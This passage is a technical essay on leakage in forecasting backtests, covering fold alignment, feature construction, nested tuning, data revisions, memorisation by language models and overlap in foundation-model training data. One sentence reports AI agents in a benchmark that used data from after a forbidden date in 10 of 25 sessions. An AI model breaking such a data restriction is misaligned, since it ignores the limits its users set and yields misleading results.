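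A local model for A is safe because it uses only A's rows. The function also ignores gaps in the dates, so 24 rows may cover more than 24 months.

Counting back from the end of each series causes the opposite problem. Nixtla's *end to end walkthrough* for its mlforecast library says the splits come from "removing the last portions of the series". With a one-month test, the last portion is month 60 for A but month 48 for B. The model that forecasts B's month 48 therefore trains on the other products' sales up to month 59. Of the 252 training rows for the six products, 59 are from month 48 or later.

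A user described this problem in a GitHub discussion. His series ended on different dates, so he expected the cutoff dates within a fold to differ and data from the test period to enter training. The reply did not dispute this and recommended making the splits by hand. It said the built-in function could not cut every series on the same date because some series would not cover the whole forecast horizon.

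The library still appears to work this way. Nixtla's *Cross validation* guide does not mention unequal end dates. *Enhancement/faster backtest*, a code change that janrth (2026) proposed in March, would speed up the splitting but still calculate the boundaries separately for each series. Its speed test used series that all end on the same date, so it could not have shown the problem.

Fortunately, mlforecast's output includes a cutoff date for every forecast. If forecasts from the same fold have different cutoffs, the folds are misaligned.

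The solution is to split the data by date, as in the monthly loop, and match the forecasts to the outcomes afterwards. A product without an outcome then drops out during matching, without changing the cutoff for other products.

### Predictors from the target month

Even with correctly aligned folds, a predictor may contain information from the month being forecast. Cerqua and colleagues recommend using only predictors that never change or that were measured at least one period before the outcome.

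They give two statistical reasons: a same-month predictor may reflect the same shock as the outcome, and it may even be a result of the outcome. For example, an advertisement may raise both sales and visits to a product's web page in month 37, or buyers may return to the page to track their orders. There is also a practical reason, which is that a forecaster who has to wait for month 37's visits may have the sales figures by then.

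Some values for the target month are known in advance, such as the number of weekends or a price the shop has already set. These are safe to use as long as the tester uses the planned value. If the shop planned a price of \$20 but cut it to \$15 halfway through the month because sales were slow, the actual average price leaks information about sales.

A predictor calculated from the outcome is even worse. Cerqua and colleagues give the example of predicting income growth from the same year's income. Anyone who also has last year's income can then calculate the growth directly.

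Hewamalage and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which a forecast for tomorrow uses summary statistics for the whole of today. It can't run until midnight, so people who work from nine to five don't see it until the next morning, when it is effectively a same-day forecast. A monthly forecast has the same problem if it needs complete sales for month 36 but the shop must have it by the 25th of that month. The tester should therefore set the origin to the date the forecast is due.

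### Features computed on the full sample

Many testers clean and transform the whole dataset before the backtest. Hewamalage and colleagues warn about smoothing, normalising or decomposing a series (separating its trend from its seasonal pattern) before splitting it. The amount of leakage depends on how directly the transformed data reveal the next value.

A centred moving average can reveal it exactly. Suppose product A sold 116 units in month 46, 120 in month 47 and 124 in month 48. The three-month centred average for month 47 is 120. At origin 47, a model that has this average and the last two sales figures can calculate the next one:

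$$3 \times 120 - 116 - 120 = 124.$$

A linear regression could learn this rule from the training data and forecast perfectly. An average of the latest three months, 45 to 47, would be safe.

Filling in missing values can cause the same problem. Suppose D sold 80 units in month 39 and 100 in month 41, with no figure for month 40. Linear interpolation fills the gap with 90. At origin 40, a model can then extend the line from 80 through 90 to reach exactly 100, the value it is supposed to forecast. Repeating the last known value is cruder but uses no later data.

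An entity's average over the full sample leaks less, but it favours entities with short histories. Suppose the mean never shifts and the forecast for month 55 is the product's average. F has six months of sales by origin 54, so the earlier formula, $\sigma^2(1+1/n)$, gives an expected squared error of $1.17\sigma^2$. If the average covers all 12 of F's months, including the target, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2(1-1/12)$, or $0.92\sigma^2$. Leakage therefore reduces F's error by 21%, compared with about 3% for A, which has 60 months of sales.

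This could make a model look good at forecasting new products only because it had access to their later sales. Scaling each product by its own full-sample mean and standard deviation has a similar effect. If a growing product's sales at month 24 are 1.5 standard deviations below its full-sample average, the scaled value shows that they are likely to rise.

The same applies to descriptive features, such as the strength of a product's seasonal pattern. Hewamalage and colleagues note that these should be calculated from the training data alone and may need recalculating as the origin moves, which can take a lot of computation. Recalculating them once a year is a reasonable compromise, because a feature calculated at origin 36 uses only older data and so causes no leakage at origin 40.

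### Tuning on later months

Future data can influence a model's settings even when the model is trained only on past data. Suppose the tester runs a backtest over months 37 to 60 with several window lengths and finds that 12 months gives the lowest error. Nobody could have known this at origin 36. If sales shifted to a new level in month 40, the short window may have had the lowest error only because of that shift.

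Picking the best of several settings also partly selects for luck. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and the parts of their monthly squared errors that differ between settings are independent, with a standard deviation of $0.3\sigma^2$. Over 36 months, the best of the ten will on average appear about $0.08\sigma^2$ better than it really is, an advantage that a rival model with only one setting doesn't get.

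Ordinary cross-validation within the training data doesn't use the test months, but it is poorly suited to tuning a forecasting model. Cerqua and colleagues point out that most user-friendly machine-learning packages use random folds by default. At origin 36, such a package might choose the settings that best predict month 20 from data that include months 21 to 36. This doesn't inflate the final score, because every month used comes before the target, but it may select settings that forecast badly. Common time-ordered splitters, such as scikit-learn's, suit only a single series, so a panel needs a tool such as panelsplit.

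The safe method is nested tuning, which runs a small backtest inside the training data. At origin 36, the tester could do the following:

1. For each setting, forecast months 25 to 36 from origins 24 to 35.
2. Choose the setting with the lowest average error.
3. Fit the model with that setting on all data up to month 36.
4. Forecast month 37.

With a minimum history of 24 months, the inner backtest gives 30 forecasts per setting: 12 each for A and B and 6 for C. This is few enough that the tester should compare only a few settings. The documentation of the forecasting package macroforecast describes several designs for the inner test, including a single block of months at the end of the training data and a series of one-step forecasts like the one above.

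Nested tuning takes far fewer fits when the inner and outer backtests share stored forecasts. With ten settings, the tester can run all of them at origins 24 to 59, which takes 360 fits, and store every forecast. At each origin from 36 onwards, the tester picks the setting with the lowest error over the previous 12 months and scores only that setting's forecast. Running a new inner backtest from scratch at each of these origins would take 2,904 fits in total.

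This leaves only 24 months of forecasts to score, because the first 12 months are used only for tuning. If that is too few, the tester can fix the settings in advance. For linear models, Cerqua and colleagues also mention information criteria, which measure how well a model fits, with a penalty for each extra parameter. These can be calculated from the training data and take far less computing time than cross-validation.

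In general, every step that learns from the data belongs inside the monthly loop. This includes estimating scaling constants, gap-filling values and entity averages, as well as choosing the predictors and the model's settings. Fixed operations that use only current or past values, such as taking logarithms, can stay outside.

### Changing the future to test the code

A simple test can catch many of these mistakes. The tester picks an origin, say month 47, and stores the forecasts for month 48. The tester then replaces every value after month 47 in the raw data with random numbers, reruns the whole procedure and compares the forecasts. If any forecast changes, later data affected it.

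The rerun must include cleaning and tuning, since many leaks start there. It must also use the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), because otherwise a neural network's forecasts may change even without a leak. The tester should repeat the test for at least an early, a middle and a late origin, because a leak may affect only some months.

The test is worth repeating with the later rows deleted instead of scrambled. Scrambling doesn't change the number of rows, so it can't detect a rule that depends only on that number, such as keeping products with at least 48 months of data. Deleting the rows would change which products pass that rule.

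*Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) formalizes this test. A procedure is free of look-ahead bias if, at every date, it makes the same decision on any two datasets that agree on everything available by then.

A test on actual data can prove that a leak exists but not that there is none. For example, the code might leak only in months with sales above 1,000 units, and the random numbers used in the test might never exceed 1,000. Fonseca proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every procedure, whether it leaks if the date on which a value becomes available can depend on other values in the data. A procedure could then simulate any computer program and use a future value only if the program stops. Checking it for leaks would require deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no algorithm can do in general.

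In most real forecasting code, these dates come from a schedule instead. For such code, Fonseca built a checker that reads the code without running it. For each calculated value, it finds the latest date on which any of the value's inputs became available, and it rejects the code if a forecast depends on anything that became available after the origin. Labelling a value with an earlier date does not prevent the rejection. The time the check takes grows in proportion to the length of the code.

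Fonseca planted 33 leaks to compare the methods. The checker found all of them, while a test that compared two runs, like the one above, missed 18. A third method, which processes the data in pieces of different lengths and compares the results, missed all 33. Fonseca designed these leaks to be hard to find, so the two-run test probably does better on ordinary mistakes.

The checker sometimes rejects safe code, such as code that adds a future value and then subtracts it. It also relies on correct availability dates in the data, and reading the code can't show what a pretrained model has learned about the test period.

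### Changing one convention at a time

Finding a leak doesn't show how much it matters. *When Alpha Disappears* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of leaks in stock trading by starting with a clean backtest and introducing one mistake at a time, while keeping the data, model, training periods and trading costs the same. It calls the resulting change in the score the leakage gain.

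The study used daily prices for 439 US and 186 Chinese stocks, and its test period ran from 2016 to 2024. Each strategy bought the 10% of stocks with the best forecasts. The main score was the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by the volatility of returns. Without leakage, it ranged from -0.20 to 0.93.

The table shows the average gain across four types of model: boosted decision trees, a network that uses links between stocks, and two kinds of neural network that read series in order.

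| Mistake | US | China |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling features reach three days into the future | 12.10 | 15.68 |
| Trade at the day's opening price using data from the whole day | 12.04 | 15.94 |
| Scale the predictors using the full sample | 0.09 | -0.01 |
| Estimate links between stocks using later returns | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Trade at the closing price using data from the close | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The first two mistakes made weak strategies look impossibly good, while the other three had little effect. Yearly results showed the same pattern, so a few unusual years don't explain it.

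The small effect of full-sample scaling is to be expected. Zhang and colleagues subtracted one constant from every value of a predictor and divided the results by another, which keeps the values in the same order. A decision tree can therefore make almost the same splits, and a linear regression can adjust its coefficients to cancel the change. Scaling each product separately can still be unsafe in a short monthly panel, where the scaled values can reveal whether sales will rise.

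Zhang and colleagues also checked that the gains came from the future data. When they altered later values, only the forecasts with future-looking features changed. When they hid the information that became available after the market opened, the gain from the opening-price mistake fell sharply.

The same approach can measure leakage between entities. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* compares two training sets of 484 series and keeps a separate series for testing. The clean set has 205,854 values, and the leaky one has 205,859, of which 1,600 fall within the test period. Because the sets are almost the same size, a difference in accuracy is unlikely to come from the amount of training data.

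Someone testing monthly forecasts could use this method to judge an old backtest found to contain a mistake. If correcting the mistake barely changes any model's forecast errors, the old ranking may still be usable, but if the errors change a lot, the tester should discard the old results.

Testing mistakes one at a time can miss the effects of combining them, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study combinations. In the county data, the random split and the same-year predictors together raised the AUC by about twice the sum of their separate effects. A tester who finds two leaks should therefore also measure the effect of correcting both at once.

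## Leakage through revised data and pretrained models

A backtest can split the data correctly and still leak later information. The figures in today's dataset may differ from those available at the origin, and a pretrained model may have been trained on data from after the origin. Scrambling the months after the origin detects neither problem, because revised figures keep their earlier dates and the model has already been trained.

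### Publication delays

Suppose a statistics office publishes its retail sales index on the 15th of the following month, and a shop forecasts February's index on 31 January.

| Date | Event | Newest figure available |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | The office publishes December's figure | December |
| 31 January | The shop forecasts February's figure (the origin) | December |
| 15 February | The office publishes January's figure | January |
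| 15 March | The office publishes February's figure and the shop scores its forecast | February |

The forecast is nominally one month ahead, but it has to cover two months of change, from December to February. If the index is a random walk whose monthly changes have variance $\sigma^2$, the naive forecast has an expected squared error of $2\sigma^2$. A backtest that uses January's figure because it is dated January would give an expected squared error of only $\sigma^2$, half the true value.

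The training pairs need the same gap between input and outcome. On 31 January, the newest possible pair has December's figure as its outcome and should have October's as its input, because October's was the newest figure available on 30 November. A model trained on pairs one month apart would learn the wrong relationship.

In a panel, the publication delay may also differ between entities. If one firm reports its sales after 10 days and another after 50, the newest figure on 31 January is December's for the first firm and November's for the second. The tester should therefore use only rows published by the forecast date. If publication dates are missing, a cautious substitute is to assume the longest usual delay for each source.

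### Revisions and vintages

Published figures also change. An estimate of January's employment can have one value in February, another in March and a substantially different one after an annual revision. Ahmed (2026) gives this example in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, which proposes a protocol for backtesting on revised data.

Company data can change too. Suppose the shop deducts returned goods from sales for the month in which it sold them, and most returns arrive within two months. The table shows product A's sales as the shop's records stood on four dates.

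| Month of sale | End of month 46 | End of month 47 | End of month 48 | End of month 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 125 | 118 | 116 | 116 |
| 47 | | 129 | 122 | 120 |
| 48 | | | 133 | 124 |

Each figure has two dates, the month it describes and the date it became available. A vintage is a dataset as it stood on a given date, so each column of the table is a vintage. At origin 47, the forecaster had 118 and 129 for the last two months, but someone who downloads the data later will find 116 and 120 for those months.

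To rebuild old vintages, the tester needs the first and last date on which each value was current. If a value $x$ for entity $i$ in month $t$ was current from date $v$ to date $u$, then the value at origin $o$ is

$$y_{i,t}^{[o]} = x \quad \text{if } v \le o \le u.$$

The end date $u$ serves only to pick the right value. It must not be a model input, because nobody at the origin knew when the next revision would come.

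Ahmed also rebuilds the inputs of every training example as they stood at that example's own origin. At origin 47, the training pair for origin 46 still uses 125 as the input for month 46, even though the shop has since corrected it to 118. The model should learn from uncorrected figures because it will have to forecast from them.

ALFRED, an archive run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, keeps old vintages of economic series. Its earliest value for a month is not always the first one published, because a series may have been revised many times before it was added to the archive. As with backfilled entities, the tester has to check when record-keeping really began.

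### Which value counts as the outcome

Product A's sales for month 48 were 133 at first and 124 after returns, so the tester has to choose which figure to score against. The choice can reverse the effect of using revised data. These are the absolute errors of the naive forecast at origin 47:

| Data used | Forecast | Error against first figure (133) | Error against later figure (124) |
|---|---|---|---|
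| Vintage from the end of month 47 | 129 | 4 | 5 |
| Revised data | 120 | 13 | 4 |

Using revised data as input makes the forecast look slightly better when it is scored against the later figure and much worse when it is scored against the first one. The first figures for months 47 and 48 both include goods that customers will return, so the first figure for month 47 predicts the one for month 48 fairly well.

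Either outcome can be reasonable. A warehouse has to ship all 133 units, while the finance department cares about the 124 that customers keep. It is important to choose before running the backtest and to give every month the same time to settle. Ahmed's default is the value in force 180 days after first publication. Scoring against the latest download would give old months years of revisions and recent months hardly any.

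The model may be trained on an outcome only once that outcome is available. On 31 December, under the statistics office's schedule, the newest first figure is November's, published on 15 December. The newest 180-day figure is May's, which was published on 15 June and reached 180 days on 12 December. Training on settled values therefore leaves out the latest six months of outcomes, which is half the data for a product with only a year of history.

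Ahmed compared original and revised inputs only on artificial series with built-in revisions, using 48 forecasts for each outcome. Replacing the original inputs with later revisions reduced a simple autoregressive model's mean absolute error against the 180-day value from 0.748 to 0.671, but raised its error against the first release from 0.979 to 1.173. Only the increase was clearly larger than expected by chance. The experiment confirms that revised inputs can lower or raise the measured error, but the size of the effect depends on how Ahmed generated the revisions.

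Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, assembled quarterly snapshots of major US economic series and gave an example in which revisions changed the forecasts. Stark and Croushore (2002), in *Forecasting with a Real-time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, found that common error measures can be "deceptively lower" with the latest data than with the data available at the time. They advise using real-time data whenever a new model is compared with forecasts made in real time. Otherwise the new model uses revised figures that weren't available when the other forecasts were made.

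The bias from using revised data differs between series, and there is no standard correction to subtract. Ahmed cites a 2003 study by Koenig, Dolmas and Piger, which found that the choice of vintages for estimating a model also affects its later accuracy. The tester can measure the effect on a particular panel by running the backtest twice, once on vintages and once on the latest data.

If no old vintages exist, the tester can start saving a copy of the data every month. Until enough copies accumulate, the tester can favor predictors that are rarely revised, such as interest rates and market prices.

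### Outcomes stored in a language model

Rebuilding the vintages controls a model's inputs at the origin, but not what the model already learned in training. A large language model learns from text up to a date called its training cutoff. If the cutoff is December 2023 and the origin is in July 2020, that text may include reports of what happened in August 2020.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) developed a test for this in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. They had the language model Llama-3.3-70B rate 91,357 news headlines about 1,587 US companies from 2012 to 2023. It rated each headline as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the company's stock price. They then compared the ratings with the next day's returns.

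They then asked the model a second question that contained only the company's name, its ticker symbol and a date. The model had to answer whether the stock went up or down that day, or "unknown". The recall score is the probability of "up" plus the probability of "down". Kodak's stock rose by roughly 318% on 29 July 2020, the day after news of a large government loan, and the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99% for that date.

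Finally, they estimated the regression

$$\text{return} = a \cdot \text{rating} + b \cdot \text{recall} + c \cdot (\text{rating} \times \text{recall}) + \text{error},$$

with adjustments for each company and date. A positive $c$ means that the ratings predict returns more strongly where recall is high. Without any recall, a one-step better rating went with a 0.14% higher return. With full recall, it went with a 0.30% higher return. The difference was highly significant ($t = 3.64$).

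This pattern could also arise without memorisation, because average recall peaked in 2020, when prices moved unusually far, and good or bad news goes with larger returns on such days. The answers to the second question are cleaner evidence, because they predicted returns without any headline ($t = 3.53$), and only where recall was high, so the model must have memorised some of the outcomes.

Recall dropped to almost zero for dates in 2024, after the cutoff, and $c$ was no longer significant. The loss of significance means little, since recall barely varied that year. The ratings still predicted returns in 2024, and each step was associated with a 0.44% higher return, so the model evidently didn't depend on memorised outcomes alone.

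Gao and colleagues repeated the test on 106,994 earnings calls from 2006 to 2020, using the model's assessment of each call to predict investment two quarters later. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall strengthened the prediction by 12% of its average effect, compared with 32% for the headlines, and the evidence was weaker ($t = 2.01$). Memorisation therefore has to be tested separately for each forecasting task. The test takes little compute but requires access to the model's answer probabilities.

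### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) show why it is unreliable to use a simpler check for leakage, which compares a model's accuracy before and after its training cutoff. Under this check, a drop in accuracy after the cutoff suggests that the earlier scores contained leakage.

One study tested five leading language models on real-world forecasting questions from ForecastBench. Every question was settled at least 30 days after the model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an answer. The study split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models still did better on the earlier half, which people usually take as a sign of leakage.

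Zhang and Stadie attribute the gap to recency. A model has fresher background knowledge about the months around its cutoff than about later ones, and using that knowledge is legitimate. They prove that backtest scores alone can't separate recency from leakage, however many forecasts are scored.

One way to distinguish memorised outcomes from background knowledge is to look for a sudden drop in forecast accuracy at the model's training cutoff. Background knowledge should go out of date gradually, whereas memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's forecasts with archived forecasts that older GPT-5 models had made in real time. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between its probability and the outcome (1 or 0). GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 larger in the 90 days before its December 2025 cutoff than in the 90 days after it (95% confidence interval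 0.057 to 0.124). Only 60 of the 399 questions fell before the cutoff.

A second comparison, using models from other companies as the reference, found no significant jump for GPT-5.5 or three other models. These tests could reliably detect only jumps of at least about 0.05 to 0.11, so they may have missed smaller leaks.

To check the method, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on news-style documents about 988 questions. The documents stated the outcomes for one copy but not for the other. The copy trained with outcomes gained more on questions with more documents, from nothing with no documents to 0.063 with 64. The jump at the artificial cutoff was 0.052, more than twice the true average gain of 0.024.

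The method overestimated the leakage partly because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the trained copy leaned towards "no" on everything. This made its later forecasts worse and the jump look bigger. GPT-5.5's jump is therefore better evidence that some leakage exists than of its size.

Even partial memorisation can distort a score. If leakage moves a leak-free forecast a fraction $w$ of the way towards the outcome, the squared error becomes $(1-w)^2$ times the original. For example, if the leak-free forecast for product A is 116 and the outcome is 124, the squared error is 64. Moving the forecast halfway, to 120, reduces the squared error by 75%, to 16.

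The largest published gap comes from *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that keeps adding new events. On tasks about the direction of stock prices, language models did 147% better on average, in relative terms, on data from January 2023 to June 2024 than on data from after their cutoffs. Memorisation plausibly caused much of this gain, but the markets also differed between the two periods, so the figure, like any before-and-after comparison, can't isolate the effect of memorisation.

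Models for which leakage can be ruled out in two periods help to judge whether those periods are equally hard. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) includes two such models, identified by their documented training data. Their results differed by less than 2% between the periods. If another model showed a large gap on the same tasks, it would be harder to explain by difficulty alone, though recency could still contribute.

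### Overlap in the training data of time-series models

A time-series foundation model learns from a large collection of numerical series and can then forecast new ones without further training. Much of the training data comes from public archives that are also used for benchmarks.

*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* tracks how 401 datasets were used to develop 22 models. Only 6% of the datasets had never been used to train any of them. For example, a dataset on Australian electricity demand was training data for Lag-Llama and Timer but test data for Chronos and TimesFM. Overlap is hard to spot because archives rename, rescale and shorten datasets. One electricity dataset appears under at least three names.

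Indirect leakage through related series can be large. The paper describes an experiment in which Rodrigo and Ortiz forecast metro passengers in Madrid with a model trained only on other public transport, such as buses and trains. The mean absolute error was 439 when the training series stopped before the test period and 248, or 43% lower, when they continued into it.

The effect was smaller when the related series made up only a small part of the training data. In the paper's own experiment on the S&P 500, the two versions of the model differed only in their training data for seven other stock indices. Up to 1 May 2020, the version trained on index data that included the 2020 crash had an average error of about 190, compared with about 217 for the other. After that date, their errors were almost equal.

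The daily version of a monthly panel is an easily overlooked source of overlap, because a model trained on daily sales has indirectly learned from the monthly totals. The paper recommends treating versions of a series at different frequencies as related, although some developers treat them as independent.

Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) provide the best counter-evidence in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*. They compared US rain gauges in Chronos's training data with nearby gauges outside it, over the same years. They confirmed the overlap with the training data value by value for 299 of 300 test periods. Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges from its training data, but so did models trained without them. Those gauges were probably harder to forecast.

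After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues estimate that training on a gauge's own record improved Chronos's loss by at most about 5% to 6%. They used the loss that Chronos minimises in training because ordinary accuracy measures hardly distinguished the models on data with so many dry days. The study could reliably detect only a true advantage of 11.5% or more.

A second experiment suggests why the effect was so small. Yang and colleagues added copies of rainfall records to the training data of six models and continued training. Exact copies had a detectable effect in five of the models, after 8 to 80 exposures, but not in the sixth. In Chronos's original training, each day of a gauge's record probably appeared only about once. But in the two versions of TimesFM, close copies and mixtures of series also had an effect.

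These results make direct overlap less worrying for Chronos, at least on daily rainfall. They don't show whether leakage is a problem in panels with strong common shocks, because both groups of gauges had related weather data in Chronos's training set, so any benefit from shared storms largely cancels out of the comparison. In the Madrid experiment, that kind of benefit was large. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the model Moirai did worse on most affected datasets after its developers retrained it without those datasets.

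### Search results from after the origin

Some forecasting systems let a language model search for news before it makes a forecast. The search can also cause leakage, even if the model's own cutoff is early enough.

A search limited to articles published before the origin can still leak later information. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, point out that publishers edit web pages without changing their dates. Search engines also rank old pages by clicks and links that came later. An article that seemed minor at the time may appear first because the event it mentions turned out to matter. Kong and colleagues reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance and found that only 26.8% acknowledged look-ahead bias.

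Tan and colleagues had 47 experts check 500 search results for leaks. Without screening, 43 results (8.6%) contained information from after the origin. Tan and colleagues then had two language models check each result, and kept it only if both models agreed that it was genuine and agreed on when it had become public. This reduced the leaks to 8 of 500 (1.6%).

Five of the remaining eight were wrong by only one day, which matters little for a forecast a week ahead. But a forecast usually relies on several articles. If each has an independent 1.6% chance of leaking, a forecast based on 20 articles has a 28% chance of including at least one leak. Screening also discarded 24% to 73% of the events, depending on the subject.

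Systems that collect their own data make similar mistakes. *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that had to find financial data online, build a trading strategy for a simulated investor and backtest it without using data from after a set date. The agents delivered the requested strategy in 25 of 120 sessions, but in 10 of those 25 they used data from after that date.

Copies of web pages archived before the origin are the safest source because they exclude later edits, but they exist only if someone saved them at the time. Any ranking of these pages must also use only information from before the origin.

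### What each remedy removes and costs

The most direct remedy for leakage in the model's parameters is to train a model only on text from before the origin. Gao and colleagues mention such a model by Kelly and co-authors, which has 4 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of date-filtered text. Llama-3.3-70B has about 17 times as many parameters. A backtest with 36 monthly origins would strictly need 36 such models. Training one a year would take less computation, but by the last origin of each year the model would be almost a year out of date. The results would also apply to these smaller models, not to the one the forecaster plans to use.

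Masking names and dates takes far fewer resources. For example, replacing "Kodak" with "Company A" and removing the year gives the model fewer clues to the outcome. However, Gao and colleagues report that Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found masking insufficient to prevent recall, and that telling a model to ignore later events also failed. Masking can also remove useful information, such as the calendar month a model needs to anticipate Christmas sales or the product name it needs to tell toys from garden chairs.

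Scoring forecasts only for months after the training cutoff removes memorised outcomes without changing the model or its inputs. This requires a fixed version of the model, because a later update may have been trained on newer data. The stated cutoff may also be inaccurate. Kong and colleagues note that some models have produced details of events after their stated cutoffs, while Cao and colleagues cite evidence that the effective cutoff can be months earlier than the stated one. Leaving a one-month gap between the stated cutoff and the first scored month, as Zhang and Stadie did, gives some protection.

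This method doesn't prevent leakage through revised inputs or web searches. Live forecasting does, because the forecaster stores each prediction before the outcome exists. It also prevents the tester from adjusting the procedure after seeing the results. However, live forecasting is slow, because a monthly panel adds only one month of outcomes at a time.

### How many months are left

Few months are available for testing after a recent cutoff. Zhang and Stadie list a cutoff of December 2025 for GPT-5.5 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7. The table shows how many target months a tester could score on 5 December 2026, assuming each cutoff falls at the end of the listed month.

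| Outcome used for scoring | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Available at the end of the month | 11 | 10 |
| First published 15 days later | 10 | 9 |
| Value 180 days after first publication | 4 | 3 |

For GPT-5.5, the first published figures cover January to October 2026. This leaves out November and December, which may be a shop's most important months. A one-month gap after the cutoff would also remove January. When several models are compared, the evaluation should start after the latest of their cutoffs, so a comparison of these two would cover nine months.

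By the earlier formula, the standard error of an average loss differential is $0.32s$ after 10 independent months and $0.17s$ after 36. The difference between two models must therefore be almost twice as large to be detectable with 10 months as with 36. Adding more products helps, but they all share the same 10 months and any shocks in those months.

Collecting 36 first figures for GPT-5.5 would take until January 2029. By then the model would be three years old, and few people would still need to know how well it forecasts. Waiting for a long test period is therefore rarely practical with language models, but it may be feasible for a time-series model that a company plans to use for years.

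A sensible compromise for a pretrained model is to use the months after the cutoff as the main evidence and report a longer backtest as exploratory, as Ahmed suggests for tests with uncertain overlap. The shop can also start saving its forecasts every month with the data vintage and exact model version. After a year, it will have a live test covering every calendar month, and it can use the saved vintages to backtest other models.

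## Unequal training histories and fair comparison

A backtest without leakage can still mislead if its forecasts are based on very different amounts of data. In the six-product panel, a local model's forecast for product E from 12 months of sales should have a larger error on average than its forecast for product A from 59 months, even if the products are equally predictable and the market never changes.

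### Error variance and length of history

Suppose the outcome is a linear function of some predictors plus noise, $y_s = x_s'\beta + \varepsilon_s$. The noise is independent from month to month with variance $\sigma^2$, and the forecaster knows next month's predictors in advance. Least squares on $t$ months of data gives

$$b = (X'X)^{-1}X'y = \beta + (X'X)^{-1}X'\varepsilon,$$

where each row of $X$ holds one month's predictors. The estimate $b$ therefore varies around $\beta$ with variance $\sigma^2(X'X)^{-1}$. The forecast error for the next month is

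$$y_{t+1} - x_{t+1}'b = \varepsilon_{t+1} - x_{t+1}'(b-\beta).$$

Next month's noise is independent of the past noise that affected $b$, so the two variances add up to

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + x_{t+1}'(X'X)^{-1}x_{t+1}\right).$$

The 1 stands for noise that no model can remove, and the other term is estimation error. If the only predictor is a constant, $X$ is a column of $t$ ones and $X'X = t$. The variance is then $\sigma^2(1+1/t)$, the earlier formula for a forecast that averages all past months. (The general formula treats the predictors as unrelated to past noise, so it is only approximate for a model that uses last month's sales.)

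Estimation error also depends on how unusual next month's predictors are. With a constant and one other predictor, such as price, the variance is

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{t}+\frac{(x_{t+1}-\bar x)^2}{t\,s^2}\right),$$

where $\bar x$ and $s^2$ are the average and variance of past prices. For E with 12 months of history, this is $1.08\sigma^2$ at an average price and $1.42\sigma^2$ at a price two standard deviations from average. For A with 59 months, it is only $1.08\sigma^2$ even at the unusual price. Pesaran and colleagues found a similar pattern in quarterly forecasts of US house prices. Models fitted to one metropolitan area at a time were the most accurate of eight methods for 27% of areas when the predictors were near their averages, but for only 1% over all quarters.

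Averaging over possible predictor values gives the expected error for a given length of history. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, prove that with $p$ predictors, the estimation error at new predictor values is on average at least $\sigma^2 p/t$, which is the average at the values in the training data. For $p$ independent normal predictors with mean zero and no constant, their expression works out to

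$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{t-p-1}.$$

With ten predictors and 24 months, this is $0.77\sigma^2$, almost twice the $0.42\sigma^2$ that $p/t$ would give. With 60 months, the two figures are $0.20\sigma^2$ and $0.17\sigma^2$.

### A ranking that reverses

This is enough to change which model has the lower error. Suppose the outcome has noise variance 1 and the ten predictors explain a further variance of 0.5. A regression on all ten predictors has an expected squared error of $1+10/(t-11)$. A forecast equal to the average of past months has an expected squared error of $1.5(1+1/t)$.

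| Months of history | Regression | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11.00 | 1.63 |
| 18 | 2.43 | 1.58 |
| 24 | 1.77 | 1.56 |
| 30 | 1.53 | 1.55 |
| 36 | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| 60 | 1.20 | 1.53 |

The plain average wins up to month 29 and the regression wins from month 30. (The regression has a small advantage here because it doesn't have to estimate a constant. If it did, the two would tie at month 32.)

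The average score across all forecasts depends on the mix of history lengths. If some forecasts use 24 months of history and the rest use 60, the plain average performs best overall when the 24-month forecasts make up more than about 61% of the total.

The minimum history affects this mix. Suppose every product in the six-product panel follows this model, the tester fits each product separately, and scoring starts at origin 24. With a minimum of 24 months, there are 126 forecasts, and the expected squared error is 1.43 for the regression and 1.54 for the plain average. With a minimum of 12 months, there are 156 forecasts, and the errors are 1.79 and 1.55, so the plain average wins even though neither model has changed. Two of the added forecasts rest on exactly 12 months of history and have very large expected errors. Without those two, the errors would be 1.67 and 1.55, and the plain average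 would still win.

Real series show the same kind of reversal. In a 2018 study by Makridakis and co-authors, simple statistical methods beat machine learning on 1,045 monthly series. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019) responded to that study in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*. They suspected that the series, which had at most 144 observations each, were too short for flexible models.

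One study tested five statistical methods, including ARIMA and exponential smoothing, and five machine-learning methods, including random forests, on 90 series of 1,000 observations each. The rolling-origin evaluation used an expanding window that began with 18 observations. The study ranked the methods at each training size and averaged the ranks over all series. For one-step forecasts, the statistical methods did better with short training sets, including those of up to 144 observations, and the machine-learning methods did better with long ones.

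The averages over all training sizes do not show this. The average rank was 5.38 for the machine-learning methods and 5.62 for the statistical ones, where 1 is best and 10 is worst. Much of that gap comes from the seasonal naive forecast, without which the statistical methods average 5.46. Short histories also have little effect on these averages, because only 127 of the 982 forecasts per series used 144 observations or fewer.

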